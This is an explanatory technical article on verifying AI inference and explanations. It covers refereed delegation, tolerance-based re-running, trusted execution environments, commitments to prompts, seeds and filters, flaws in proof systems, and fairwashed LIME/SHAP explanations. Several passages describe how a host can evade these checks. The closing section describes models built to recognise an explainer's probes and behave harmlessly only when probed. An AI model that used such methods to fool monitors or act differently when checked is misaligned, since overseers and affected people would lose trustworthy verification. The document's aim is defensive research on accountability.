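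The client pays for at least two runs instead of one. Two honest hosts also have to agree on every bit of every value, which ordinary serving software doesn't ensure. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. It made a Llama model with 8 billion weights take 98% longer to run, so two hosts using it would need about four times the computing of one ordinary host. That is still far below the factor of 50 or more for a full proof. However, RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and models that fit on one GPU, while large models usually run at lower precision on several GPUs.

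The lender can't easily use this method, because it would have to give its secret credit model to a second host that applicants believed to be independent.

### How much difference should a client accept?

Honest providers can get different texts from the same prompt and weights because of floating-point rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large Qwen model was given the same question 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different texts.

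*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines the two fields, describes the main remedies. Hosts can fix the order of operations, as with RepOps, or switch to integers, as most full proofs do. The client can also accept some difference between results, which lets hosts keep their usual software but also lets a cheating host hide changes within that tolerance.

In *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), one host runs the model and puts down a deposit. Its answer becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set period. A challenger re-runs the model, and if the results differ by more than a set tolerance, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operation. A host that loses the dispute forfeits its deposit, and the challenger receives a reward. Ordinary answers take only 0.3% longer, but someone has to keep re-running them. If no host ever cheats, challengers earn no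 rewards to cover their costs.

"Too much" has two definitions in TAO. One is a theoretical limit on the rounding error. For a sum of n numbers, the error is at most

γ Σ|xᵢ|, with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. With 32-bit numbers and n = 4,096, γ is about 0.00024. Rounding errors partly cancel, so a limit that holds with a probability of at least 99.93% is about 16 times smaller. The other definition uses measurements. Yao and colleagues ran each model on several kinds of GPU, recorded how far the results differed at each operation, and multiplied the differences by three for safety. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. But applying the measured thresholds to the disputed operation requires a committee with an honest majority.

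They then acted as a cheating host, changing intermediate values within the permitted range to try to make Qwen3-8B choose a different next token. Up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded under the tighter of the theoretical limits. None succeeded under the measured thresholds, which also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

The attack's zero success rate offers limited reassurance, because most of the target tokens were very improbable. Even in the easiest group, the targets were on average roughly 18 points behind the genuine token in the model's scores, which makes them tens of millions of times less probable. The attack reduced this gap by an average of 0.77 points, or 2.05 points when the thresholds were tripled. A token that trails by 2.05 points is about an eighth as probable as the leader. This suggests that a host could sometimes replace the most probable token with a reasonable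 alternative and stay within the tolerance, which could be enough to change a loan decision.

### Re-running a sample of answers

The client can also have a checker re-run some of the answers later, instead of using a second host. The checker can pass the prompt and reply through the model together, which uses a GPU much more efficiently than generating the text again.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host sends a fingerprint with the text. Every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. Rounding distorts large values less than small ones, which can vanish when two nearly equal numbers cancel. The checker computes the same values and compares them. For the common 16-bit format, the fingerprint passes if no more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (roughly, order of magnitude) and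 the remaining digits differ only slightly. Ong and colleagues report that the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision they tried, with no false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that a single threshold for all models missed smaller changes such as quantization.

Fingerprints of this kind also can't show where a text came from. A host could write the reply itself or use a small model, then pass the text through the promised model once to get a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a host would gain little, because it would still have to run the promised model. But they note that processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating one. A host with a cheap enough substitute could therefore still save more than half the cost.

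Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the host chose each token. Language models usually draw tokens by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a checker with the same seed can reproduce them. It then calculates

δ = (highest total) − (total of the token that the host returned).

If the host returned the token that the checker would have picked, δ is zero. Suppose two tokens have scores of 5.00 and 4.60, and the seed adds 0.10 and 0.48, for totals of 5.10 and 5.08. The checker picks the first token. An honest host with different rounding errors might pick the second, but δ would be only 0.02. A token with a total of 3.10 would give a δ of 2.00, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

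The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with those of machines known to be honest. More than 98% of an honest host's tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method separated models quantized to 4 bits from honest ones almost perfectly. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of a model's attention keys and values. Tests that compare only the distribution of outputs are much worse at detecting such changes, because they don't use the random numbers the host should have used. They are also easier to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model to make its average token as probable as the genuine model's, a test without the seed did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

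The smallest change the checker can detect depends on which machines it accepts as honest. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 from a few thousand tokens on matching hardware, but not when they accepted two types of GPU. Running the same model with a widely used software library changed the results about as much as 8-bit storage did. They excluded the library from the honest group, although a client might reasonably have accepted it.

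The tolerance matters most for single answers. Suppose that at 2% of the positions in a 300-token reply, the choice between two tokens is close enough that honest machines might differ. By picking either token at each of these six positions, a host could choose among 64 replies and blame the differences on rounding. It would have more to choose from if it could also pick the seed, so the client has to supply the seed or agree on a rule for it in advance.

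Someone with the weights and suitable hardware has to re-run the model, and the client has to trust this checker's verdict. Several independent organisations could do this for an open model. A regulator could re-run the lender's decisions if the lender gave it the credit model in confidence. Applicants would then have to trust the regulator, which many of them already do for other purposes.

### Relying on the processor

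A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The machine's owner can start a program there but can't read its memory or change it while it runs. The processor can also report which program it has loaded, a process called attestation:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a program starts in the protected area, the processor computes a hash of its code.
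3. The client sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the hash, the random number, and a public encryption key that the program has just created.
5. The client checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the hash with that of the published program.
6. The client encrypts its question with the program's key and sends it. Only the program in the protected area can decrypt it.

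A large language model also needs a GPU with a trusted execution environment. The GPU produces its own report and exchanges encrypted data with the main processor. The weights usually come in a separate file, so the program has to hash them as it loads them and refuse to start if the hash doesn't match the published commitment. Without this step, the client would learn only that the host uses a standard serving program, which can load any model.

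This approach avoids many of the problems with the other checks. The host can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and keep the weights secret. The check can cover every answer, along with the hidden instructions and the random draw used to produce it. It can also hide the client's question from the host, which a proof of inference does not.

The slowdown is also small. Phala, a company that sells access to such hardware, tested Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found an overhead below 7% for most typical language model queries, and close to zero for large models and long texts. The delay comes mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, which adds proportionally less for large models because they spend most of their time computing. Microsoft rents out machines with H100s in this mode. Apple has processed some requests from its devices on attested servers since 2024, through Private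 Cloud Compute. Apple also designs the chips in those servers, so its customers rely on one company as both host and chip manufacturer.

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program works correctly. Attestation would not have caught Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault, because the processor would have correctly reported which software it was running. A proof of inference could have exposed the fault.

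The client also has to trust the manufacturer, which could sign a false certificate by mistake, under government pressure, or after its keys are stolen. Yao and colleagues object to this dependence on a single company and to the risk that protected data leaks through side channels such as timing. Researchers have published several attacks that defeat the protections of widely used processors. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which the host, or the company it rents from, usually has. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists hosts that subvert attestation among the threats to AI governance. It rates none of the twenty mechanisms it studies for overseeing models in use as adequate against a host with the resources of a state.

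A broken environment also fails differently from a statistical check, because checking more answers would not reveal the failure. A host that extracts a chip's signing key can produce valid reports for software it isn't running, and it could continue until someone discovered the theft and the manufacturer revoked the key.

### When do random checks deter cheating?

The path test and the re-running of answers expose a given false answer only some of the time. Suppose a check detects 5% of altered answers, and that each detection is independent of the others. The probability of exposing a host that has altered m answers is

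1 − 0.95ᵐ.

If a verifier checks a random 5% of answers, a host that alters a single answer escapes detection 95% of the time. The chance of catching the host rises to 99.4% after 100 altered answers. A reseller that routinely serves a cheaper model would send that many within minutes.

If the client checks only one answer in 100, the chance of detecting each altered answer falls to 0.05%. The host could then alter about 9,200 answers before its chance of being caught reached 99%. That is still not many for a busy chat service, but a small lender might not make that many decisions in a year.

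As with proofs of randomly chosen answers, a penalty can make up for a low detection rate if the host cares only about money. The penalty has to exceed g/p, where g is the host's gain from one false answer and p is the probability of detection. If p is 5% and the host would gain $10,000, the penalty has to exceed $200,000. The client also has to be able to collect it, which is one reason to demand a deposit in advance.

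False alarms limit how large the penalty can be. If a tolerance check wrongly flags an honest host 1% of the time, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of flagging it at least once. No sensible host would put down a large deposit if a single failed check could forfeit it, so the client would have to wait until the share of failed checks was clearly higher than rounding could explain. A dispute between two hosts with exactly reproducible results doesn't have this problem, because an honest host never fails.

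The table compares a full proof with the four approaches. It assumes in every case that the client has the right commitment to the model.

| Method | What it checks | Who must be honest | What a cheat risks | Extra computing | Secret weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace sampling | One random path through the committed trace | Nobody except the client | Probable exposure for running a very different model; a chance as low as 1/N for falsifying one neuron | Milliseconds for 7 billion weights | No |
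| Refereed delegation | The step at which two hosts diverge | One of the two hosts | Certain exposure if the other host is honest; none if they collude | At least a second run; about four times the ordinary cost in total with RepOps | No, both hosts need them |
| Re-running with a tolerance | Tokens or internal values of sampled answers | The checker | Exposure after hundreds or thousands of altered tokens; little risk for one close choice | One pass over each sampled answer | Only if the checker keeps them secret |
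| Trusted execution environment | Which program and weights the processor loaded | The manufacturer and anyone with physical access | Exposure if it changes the software; none once it has broken the hardware | Below 7% in Phala's test | Yes |
| Full proof | Every step of the committed computation | Nobody except the client | Near-certain exposure for any false answer | Tens of times the ordinary cost | Yes, with zero knowledge |

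## What must a proof cover to rule out manipulation?

A full proof exposes any false step in the computation it covers, but a host can also manipulate an answer while computing every step correctly. It can run the promised model on an input the client never saw, or run it 50 times and return the result it prefers. The proof would pass in both cases if its statement required only that the committed weights turn some input into the output. To rule this out, the statement has to fix everything the host could otherwise choose.

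Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on an open language model, and a customer asks if they can get a refund for a cancelled trip.

### The whole input

Software combines the customer's question with the company's hidden instructions, passages from its refund policy and the earlier conversation, and the model reads all of this text. If the statement names only the question as input, the company can't prove even an honest answer, because the model worked from the longer text. But if the statement lets the company add any text it likes and keep it secret, the company can prove almost any answer. For example, it could instruct the model to tell every customer that refunds are impossible.

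In May 2025, a changed instruction made Grok, a chatbot that xAI develops and hosts, bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. According to an xAI explanation quoted by VentureBeat, someone bypassed the company's review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and altered the hidden instructions without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or publish the change. Engadget notes in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode that February.

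xAI promised more checks, a monitoring team that would work round the clock, and publication of Grok's instructions on GitHub. Publication lets anyone read and criticise the text, but readers can't tell if the servers use it. A proof can close this gap if the host commits to the instructions as well as the weights. In the May incident, the altered text would not have opened the earlier commitment, so xAI's servers could not have produced valid proofs for the affected replies. The person who made the change could have published a new commitment too, but that would have left a public record of when the text changed.

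Even a client who reads the committed instructions can't be sure what the model will do with them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand such instructions.

A commitment to the instruction file alone might not have caught a second incident, in July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced Grok's behaviour to an update to code upstream of the chatbot. Wccftech reports that the update was active for 16 hours and quotes xAI as saying the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Upstream code can add, drop or reorder text after it has read the approved file. The statement being proved therefore has to include the rule for assembling the input, and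 the client's software should keep its own copy of the conversation so that it can detect whether the host has dropped earlier turns.

To protect the applicant, the lender's proof must likewise start from the submitted form, because the lender's software turns that form into numbers before the credit model runs. If the proof starts from those numbers, the lender can halve the applicant's income beforehand and still produce a valid proof. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) found that research has concentrated on inference and largely neglected this preparation of the data.

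For retrieved documents, the proof must cover the search that selected them as well as a commitment to the collection they come from. Otherwise, the travel company could keep both its current refund policy and a stricter one from two years ago, give the model the old policy, and truthfully prove that the document belongs to its collection. Typically, a small model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, and the software picks the passages whose lists best match the question's. Comparing the question with 100,000 passages of 1,000 numbers each takes about 100 million multiplications, far fewer than a large language model needs for a single token, so proving the search should add little to the total work of proving.

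### The random draw

Suppose one randomly drawn answer in 20 would talk the customer out of claiming the refund. If the company generates n answers and looks for one of these, it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For one answer this is 5%, and for 50 answers it is 92%. The company can prove whichever one it sends.

The statement can include the seed that determines the random draws, but neither side should choose it alone. The company could try 50 seeds. The customer could do much the same if the model and instructions are public, by searching for a seed that makes the chatbot promise an absurdly large refund. They can fix the seed jointly instead:

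1. The company picks a secret random number K and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The customer's software picks a random number q and sends it with the question.
3. The company computes the seed s = Hash(K, q).
4. The company proves that it used this seed, without revealing K.

The company can't change K after it learns q, and the customer can't steer the seed without knowing K.

This protects the customer only if the company gets only one try. If the company can report a technical fault and ask for the question again with a new q, it gets another draw. With one attempt and five retries, it would have a 26% chance of getting the answer it wants. The customer's software should therefore send the same q whenever it repeats a question.

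The company could also get extra draws from any detail of the input that the statement leaves open. For example, six policy passages can appear in 720 orders, and each order might lead the model to a different answer. The assembly rule therefore has to fix the order of the passages and details such as spacing and date format. The statement also has to fix the temperature and other sampling settings, because changing them could change the answer even with the same seed.

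### Between the model and the screen

Many services pass a model's answer through a filter, which may block it or replace part of it. If the proof covers only the model's raw output, the company can edit the answer and attribute the change to the filter. The company therefore has to commit to the filter too, and prove that the filter turns the raw output into the text the customer receives. If the filter is a neural network, the company needs a proof of inference for it as well. An employee's edit follows no committed rule, so the edited answer would fail verification. A company that wants staff to correct answers could send the original with its proof and mark the correction as a separate message.

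The customer also needs a trustworthy program to check the proof. If the company's own web page does the checking, it can display a green tick beside any text. The program has to come from someone other than the company, such as the maker of an independent browser extension, and must compare the proof with the text that appears on the screen. Formatting complicates this comparison because a web page can hide the word "not" or make a link lead to a different address from the one it displays. The proof should therefore cover link addresses as well as visible words, and the customer's program should do the formatting itself.

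Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, and the proof may arrive minutes later. Until then, the program has to keep the displayed text and warn the customer that it is still unverified.

### The same commitment for every client

A commitment identifies one set of weights, but the customer probably knows the model by name, and developers often update a model without changing its name. A proof for last year's version remains valid against last year's commitment. The company therefore has to publish a dated record of each version's commitments, and the customer's program has to check the proof against the commitments for the version in use that day. The company first learns the random number q with the question, so a proof that includes q can't be older than the question.

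The company could still give different people different commitments, such as one to a generous model for an auditor and one to a stricter model for customers. Each proof would pass against the commitment its reader holds. This is called equivocation, and with a secret model it would defeat much of the purpose of committing. The lender's applicants could all verify their scores without noticing that the lender had used different models to score them.

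A public append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or remove old ones, can expose this. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs its top hash. In a log with a million entries, a client needs only 20 hashes to check that the log contains a particular commitment. Another short list of hashes shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Web browsers already use such logs to help expose false website certificates.

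The log doesn't stop the lender from registering two commitments for the same period, but anyone who reads it will see both. Someone has to read it, because a client's short check only confirms that one commitment is in the log and doesn't reveal any others. The log's operator could also show auditors one version and applicants another. To prevent this, independent witnesses can countersign each new top hash after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If clients accept only hashes with enough of these signatures, the operator can't maintain two versions without the witnesses' help.

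### Requests without answers

No proof can force a host to answer. If the joint seed produces an unwelcome reply, the travel company can send nothing and blame the network. The lender can ignore applications from people it doesn't want as customers and still prove every decision it sends. A committed rule for refusals helps only when the host admits to refusing.

A record of requests can show when a host has failed to respond. The client's software can first send a commitment, which fixes the question without revealing it, and the host signs a numbered receipt. The host can't refuse receipts for awkward questions because it hasn't seen them yet, though it may still recognise the client. The client then reveals the question. By an agreed deadline, the host must send either an answer with a proof or a proof that its committed rules required it to refuse. If the host won't issue receipts, the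 client can register the commitment in a public log.

A receipt without an answer still doesn't show who is at fault, because the client might never have sent the question. The client can show that it did by posting the question in the log too, encrypted so that only the host can read it. An auditor can then look for patterns in which questions go unanswered. If 2% of applications from one district go unanswered and 15% from another, the lender should explain the difference, even though all its proofs are valid.

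### Agents that use tools

An AI agent works in several steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a program that sends payments. The model writes an instruction for the tool, the host's software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Suppose the customer asks the travel company's agent to book the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo.

| Step | What the host can prove | What depends on outside data |
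|---|---|---|
| The model writes a search request | The committed model wrote this request | Nothing new |
| A booking site returns a list of flights | The model's next input contained this list | Whether the site sent this list, and whether the list was right |
| A program sorts the flights by price | The committed program sorted the list correctly | Nothing new |
| The model picks a flight | The committed model made this choice from the sorted list | Nothing new |
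| The agent pays for the flight | The model gave the order to pay | Whether the bank and the airline carried it out |

If the company earns a commission from one airline, it could delete cheaper flights before the model reads the list, and every proof would still pass. A digital signature from the booking site would prevent this if it covered the list, the search request and the time. Ordinary web connections don't provide signatures that a customer could check later. Some newer protocols bring a third party into the encrypted connection to help establish which site sent the data. Proof of the source still doesn't show that the prices are right, or that other visitors see the same ones.

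The company could also repeat a search and pass on only the list it prefers. A proof of the model's steps wouldn't reveal the extra searches, although the booking site's records might. A proof can more easily cover tools that work on the company's own data, because the company can commit to its database in advance and prove that each query result matches it.

### Flaws in the proof system

None of these additions helps if a host can make the check accept a false statement. One possible weakness is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the client's random numbers with the output of a hash function. Cryptographers already knew of protocols that fail with every real hash function, but they had designed most of them to fail.

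In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the problem also affects a more natural design, a system based on GKR, which is a widely used protocol for computations arranged in layers. A prover who can choose the program can get a false claim about it accepted, whichever hash function the system uses. This matters for inference because, as Peng and colleagues note, many systems for proving neural networks also use GKR or the related sum-check protocol.

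In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) called the circumstances still highly contrived and did not expect practical attacks to follow, but added that the result rules out a general proof that Fiat–Shamir is secure. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* illustrates the idea with a deliberately silly false claim, but warns that a weakness that seems useless can sometimes become important.

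Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, took the threat to deployed systems more seriously. They proposed adding a computing puzzle that the prover must solve before it gets its random numbers. They rejected the obvious defence of allowing only programs too simple to compute the hash function, because hash functions are simple by design and proof systems have to handle large computations. Their security proof covers only three-message protocols, so it doesn't apply to sum-check, which has many rounds. The proof also holds only in an idealised model, and they acknowledge that attacks outside the model remain possible.

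Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, showed that the problem extends beyond GKR to systems that generate their equations from a program, including variants of the Spartan and Aurora designs. Computing the system's first random number from the generated equations instead of from the program is a fairly simple change, and Fenzi proved that it restores the security of the underlying protocol.

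The reseller has much less freedom than the provers in these attacks, because it has to prove a known architecture with published weights. A host that designs its own architecture has more room to cheat, and a host that may prove any program has the most. A client is therefore safer if someone other than the host chose the architecture and the first hash covers the complete set of equations.

Programming errors are probably a more immediate danger. *SoK* (2024), a study of 141 reported vulnerabilities in systems that use short non-interactive proofs, found that developers often leave out necessary constraints. This mistake is easy to make when converting a neural network. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) examines ezkl and zkml, two tools that turn trained models into constraints and add range checks to stop numbers from wrapping round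 the field. These checks increase the computation a proof requires, so developers have a reason to remove redundant ones, but removing a necessary one would let false answers pass.

Normal testing can easily overlook a missing constraint, because honest proofs still work. In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) instead gave proof software deliberately wrong intermediate values and checked whether it rejected them. They found 13 bugs in the tools that turn programs into constraints, seven of which affected soundness. With the same budget, tests that used only valid values revealed none of the soundness failures that the wrong values had exposed.

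Other errors affect the code that carries out the proof. The security firm Trail of Bits disclosed that several libraries had implemented Fiat–Shamir incorrectly, allowing a dishonest prover to forge proofs of random statements. Its report *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) lists 11 weeks of work reviewing ezkl, which is proof software for machine learning. A review covers one version of the code, and later updates can introduce new errors.

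Compilers can introduce errors too. A zkVM can prove the execution of any ordinary program, but the proof covers the compiled version. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) considers the case where the compiler makes a mistake, so that the proof is correct for a program that differs from the one people reviewed.

Attackers have exploited a much simpler mistake, which is leaving a proof system's setup unfinished. Some proof systems need a setup procedure before use, though Wang's does not need a trusted one. The auditing firm zkSecurity reported that the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems succeeded because developers had left out the last step of the setup. Well-intentioned hackers took about $1.5 million in one case, and someone drained 5 ether, a cryptocurrency, in the other.

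A forged proof of inference is harder to notice than missing money and might never attract attention. Cantina, another security firm, advises operators to have a way to switch off proof verification, because they often can't detect exploitation directly. It cites a missing constraint found in RISC Zero's zkVM in 2025. Once such a flaw is fixed, a host that has kept its inputs and seeds could prove its old answers again, and clients would have good reason to distrust any answer that it could no longer prove.

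### A complete statement for one chatbot answer

For an answer without tool calls, the travel company commits in advance to the model's weights W, the hidden instructions H, the document collection D, the filter F and the secret random number K, and registers these commitments in the public log. It also publishes the programs Retrieve, Assemble, Generate and Filter, which include the sampling settings.

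The customer's software knows the conversation x, including the latest question, its own random number q, the date t on the receipt, and the displayed answer z. The company then proves the following statement:

The company knows W, H, D, F and K that open the five registered commitments and satisfy

d = Retrieve(D, x)

u = Assemble(H, d, x, t)

s = Hash(K, q)

y = Generate(W, u, s)

z = Filter(F, x, y).

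A zero-knowledge proof lets the company keep secret the retrieved passages d, the full input u, the seed s, the model's raw output y and the five things it committed to.

The customer's software has to do the remaining checks itself, confirming that the log lists these commitments for the chatbot on date t, that the receipt matches x and q, and that z is exactly the text on the screen. It also needs a checking program and a set of equations that the company can't replace. If everything matches, the company's only choice after seeing the question was whether to answer. The company could still have chosen a poor model, misleading instructions or an unfair filter before the question arrived.

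## Can a host be held to an honest explanation?

A lender that turns an applicant down can prove that its committed credit model gave them 540 points, but the proof doesn't show why. If the model is a short formula, the lender could read the reasons off its coefficients. A neural network has no coefficients that a person can read this way, so the lender computes a post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction worked out after the fact. The lender chooses the software that produces the explanation and the settings it runs with.

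Suppose again that the applicant's neighbourhood did most to lower the score, and that the lender would rather blame a short credit history.

### How LIME and SHAP find reasons

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only the model's answers. It invents many applicants who resemble the real one, asks the model to judge each of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), whose paper *ExpProof* shows how to prove such an explanation, describe this as finding the coefficients w that minimise

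Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + α‖w‖₁, with πᵢ = exp(−‖x − zᵢ‖²/σ²).

Here x is the real applicant's data, zᵢ is an invented applicant and f(zᵢ) is the model's answer for them. The product w·zᵢ multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds the results. The weight πᵢ is larger for invented applicants who are more like the real one, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term penalises large coefficients and pushes unimportant ones to zero. LIME then reports the few features with the largest remaining coefficients.

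The choice of σ can change the reason the applicant receives. Suppose LIME generates only eight applicants, each of whom differs from the real one in a single feature, by one or three steps up or down. Moving up either one or three steps in neighbourhood rating adds 10 points. One extra step of credit history adds 2 points, and three steps add 24. Steps down subtract the same amounts. Without the penalty term, σ = 1 gives the neighbourhood a coefficient of 10.0 and credit history 2.0. With σ = 3, the more distant applicants count for more, and the coefficients become 4.8 and 6.7. A lender that chooses σ = 3 can therefore truthfully report that credit history was the main factor according to LIME.

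SHAP, published by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. Suppose this average is 620. It falls to 570 if everyone in the group gets the applicant's neighbourhood, to 600 if they get the applicant's credit history, and to 540 if they get both. The neighbourhood lowers the score by 50 points when SHAP adds it first and by 60 when SHAP adds it second, so its share is the average, 55. Credit history lowers the score by 20 or 30, so its share is 25, and the two shares add up to the full 80 points. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties that only this division satisfies. The shares add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets a smaller share. With many features there are too many combinations to try,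 so SHAP usually samples some and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does.

### When the explainer has something to hide

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial uses of post-hoc explanations. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get. A bank that refuses a loan has a reason to pick an explanation that is hard to attack, because the applicant may use it to contest the decision.

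An applicant can use an explanation to contest a decision, or to do better next time, only if the explanation is true. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its decision that anyone could check the explanation against. Different explanation methods measure different things, and all of them are defensible. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and an outsider would struggle to show that any of these choices was wrong.

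The reference data alone can determine the explanation. If the lender compares the applicant only with people from the same neighbourhood, SHAP gives the neighbourhood a share of zero. The choice of model can also change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on one medical dataset that agreed on 94% of predictions, and showed that SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. They also examined counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. In a German dataset with 20 features per loan applicant, a typical model allowed more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

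Even when methods disagree, some may still be useful, and a regulator could prescribe one with fixed settings. This would take away much of the lender's freedom, but the lender would still choose the model, and the applicant would have to trust that the lender had used the prescribed method and settings.

A lender that wants to hide the role of the neighbourhood therefore has three options. It can compute the explanation from a different, fairer-looking model. It can explain the right model but choose settings that obscure the neighbourhood's role. It can also build a model that gives misleading explanations even when the software computes them correctly. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair model look reasonable in these ways.

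### Proving that the lender ran LIME correctly

ExpProof addresses the first two options. The lender commits to the credit model's weights W and publishes the model's architecture and LIME's settings. For an application x, a decision o and an explanation e, the lender proves that it knows weights that open the commitment, that the model with these weights gives o for x, and that LIME run on the same model gives e. The decision and the explanation must both come from W, so the lender can't produce the explanation from a substitute model.

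The proof follows LIME through its steps:

1. The lender and the applicant jointly fix the random numbers behind the invented applicants, so that the lender can't redraw until it likes the result. The lender proves that it used these numbers, and a lookup table gives them the bell-shaped distribution that LIME normally uses.
2. The lender proves the model's prediction for the real applicant and for each of the invented ones. With 300 samples, this makes 301 predictions.
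3. A second lookup table confirms the exponentials in the distance weights.
4. The lender proves that its coefficients come close enough to minimising LIME's formula.
5. It sorts the coefficients and proves that the explanation lists the largest ones.

The fourth step would be expensive if the proof had to repeat the search for the best coefficients. Yadav and colleagues let the lender search outside the proof and prove only that the result is good. They do this with a duality gap, a standard tool in optimisation. Let X contain the invented applicants, one per row, and let y contain the model's answers, with both adjusted for the distance weights. For n samples, the lender wants to minimise

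P(w) = (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖² + α‖w‖₁.

This problem has a partner, called its dual:

D(v) = v·y − (n/2)‖v‖², where every entry of Xᵀv must lie between −α and α.

For any permitted v, D(v) is at most the minimum of P. If the lender supplies a v for which P(w) − D(v) is at most ε, then P(w) is within ε of that minimum. The proof only has to cover one evaluation of P and one of D, however long the lender searched for w and v.

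With a single sample, X = 1, y = 3 and α = 1, the problem is to minimise ½(w − 3)² + |w|. The lender claims that the best value is w = 2, for which P = 2.5, and supplies v = 1, for which D is also 2.5. The gap is zero, so no other w gives a lower P. If the lender claimed w = 1 instead, P would be 3 and the gap would be at least 0.5, because the largest permitted value of D is 2.5.

The tolerance ε has to be above zero because proof systems work with rounded numbers. This leaves the lender some freedom. In the example, with a tolerance of 0.02, any w from 1.8 to 2.2 would pass, and if two features had almost equal coefficients, the lender could choose which to list first.

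Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets, two about credit and one about income, with 14 to 23 features per person. Their neural networks had two layers with 16 hidden units each. Converting the weights to fixed-point numbers lowered accuracy by about 1%. Each explanation used 300 invented applicants and listed five features. On a 64-processor server without explicit parallelisation, the lender needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. The proof was at most 13 KB, and the applicant could check it in 0.12 seconds.

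They also checked how often LIME's weighted sum agreed with the model on points near the applicant. The variants of LIME differed only slightly, so they recommend leaving out the distance weights to reduce computation.

LIME reveals little about an applicant whom the model rejects by a wide margin, because the model rejects all the invented neighbours too. BorderLIME, another method in the paper, searches outward from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the model's behaviour around the nearest such point. Its explanations matched the model at least as well as LIME's, but the extra steps made the proofs take about four times as long. The table gives average resource use for the variant without distance weights, including tests on random forests, which combine the votes of several decision trees.

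| Credit model | Method | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

A lender could feasibly do this for every refusal. Without a proof, checking the explanations would mean collecting many decisions and explanations and looking for contradictions between them, which a single applicant can't do because they see only one of each.

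ExpProof doesn't establish which settings are fair. The lender can't change σ for one applicant after seeing the application, but it can test several values on past applications and publish the one that hides the neighbourhood most often. Someone other than the lender should therefore choose the settings.

### A model that recognises the explainer

LIME's invented applicants often look nothing like real ones. Random noise can produce a person with 1.7 children, or a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that exploit this:

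e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise.

The lender wants to use the biased rule f, and ψ is a harmless rule. A detector trained on real records and on copies altered the way LIME alters them decides which rule to apply. Real applicants get the biased rule. LIME sends the model mostly artificial applicants, so it explains the harmless rule.

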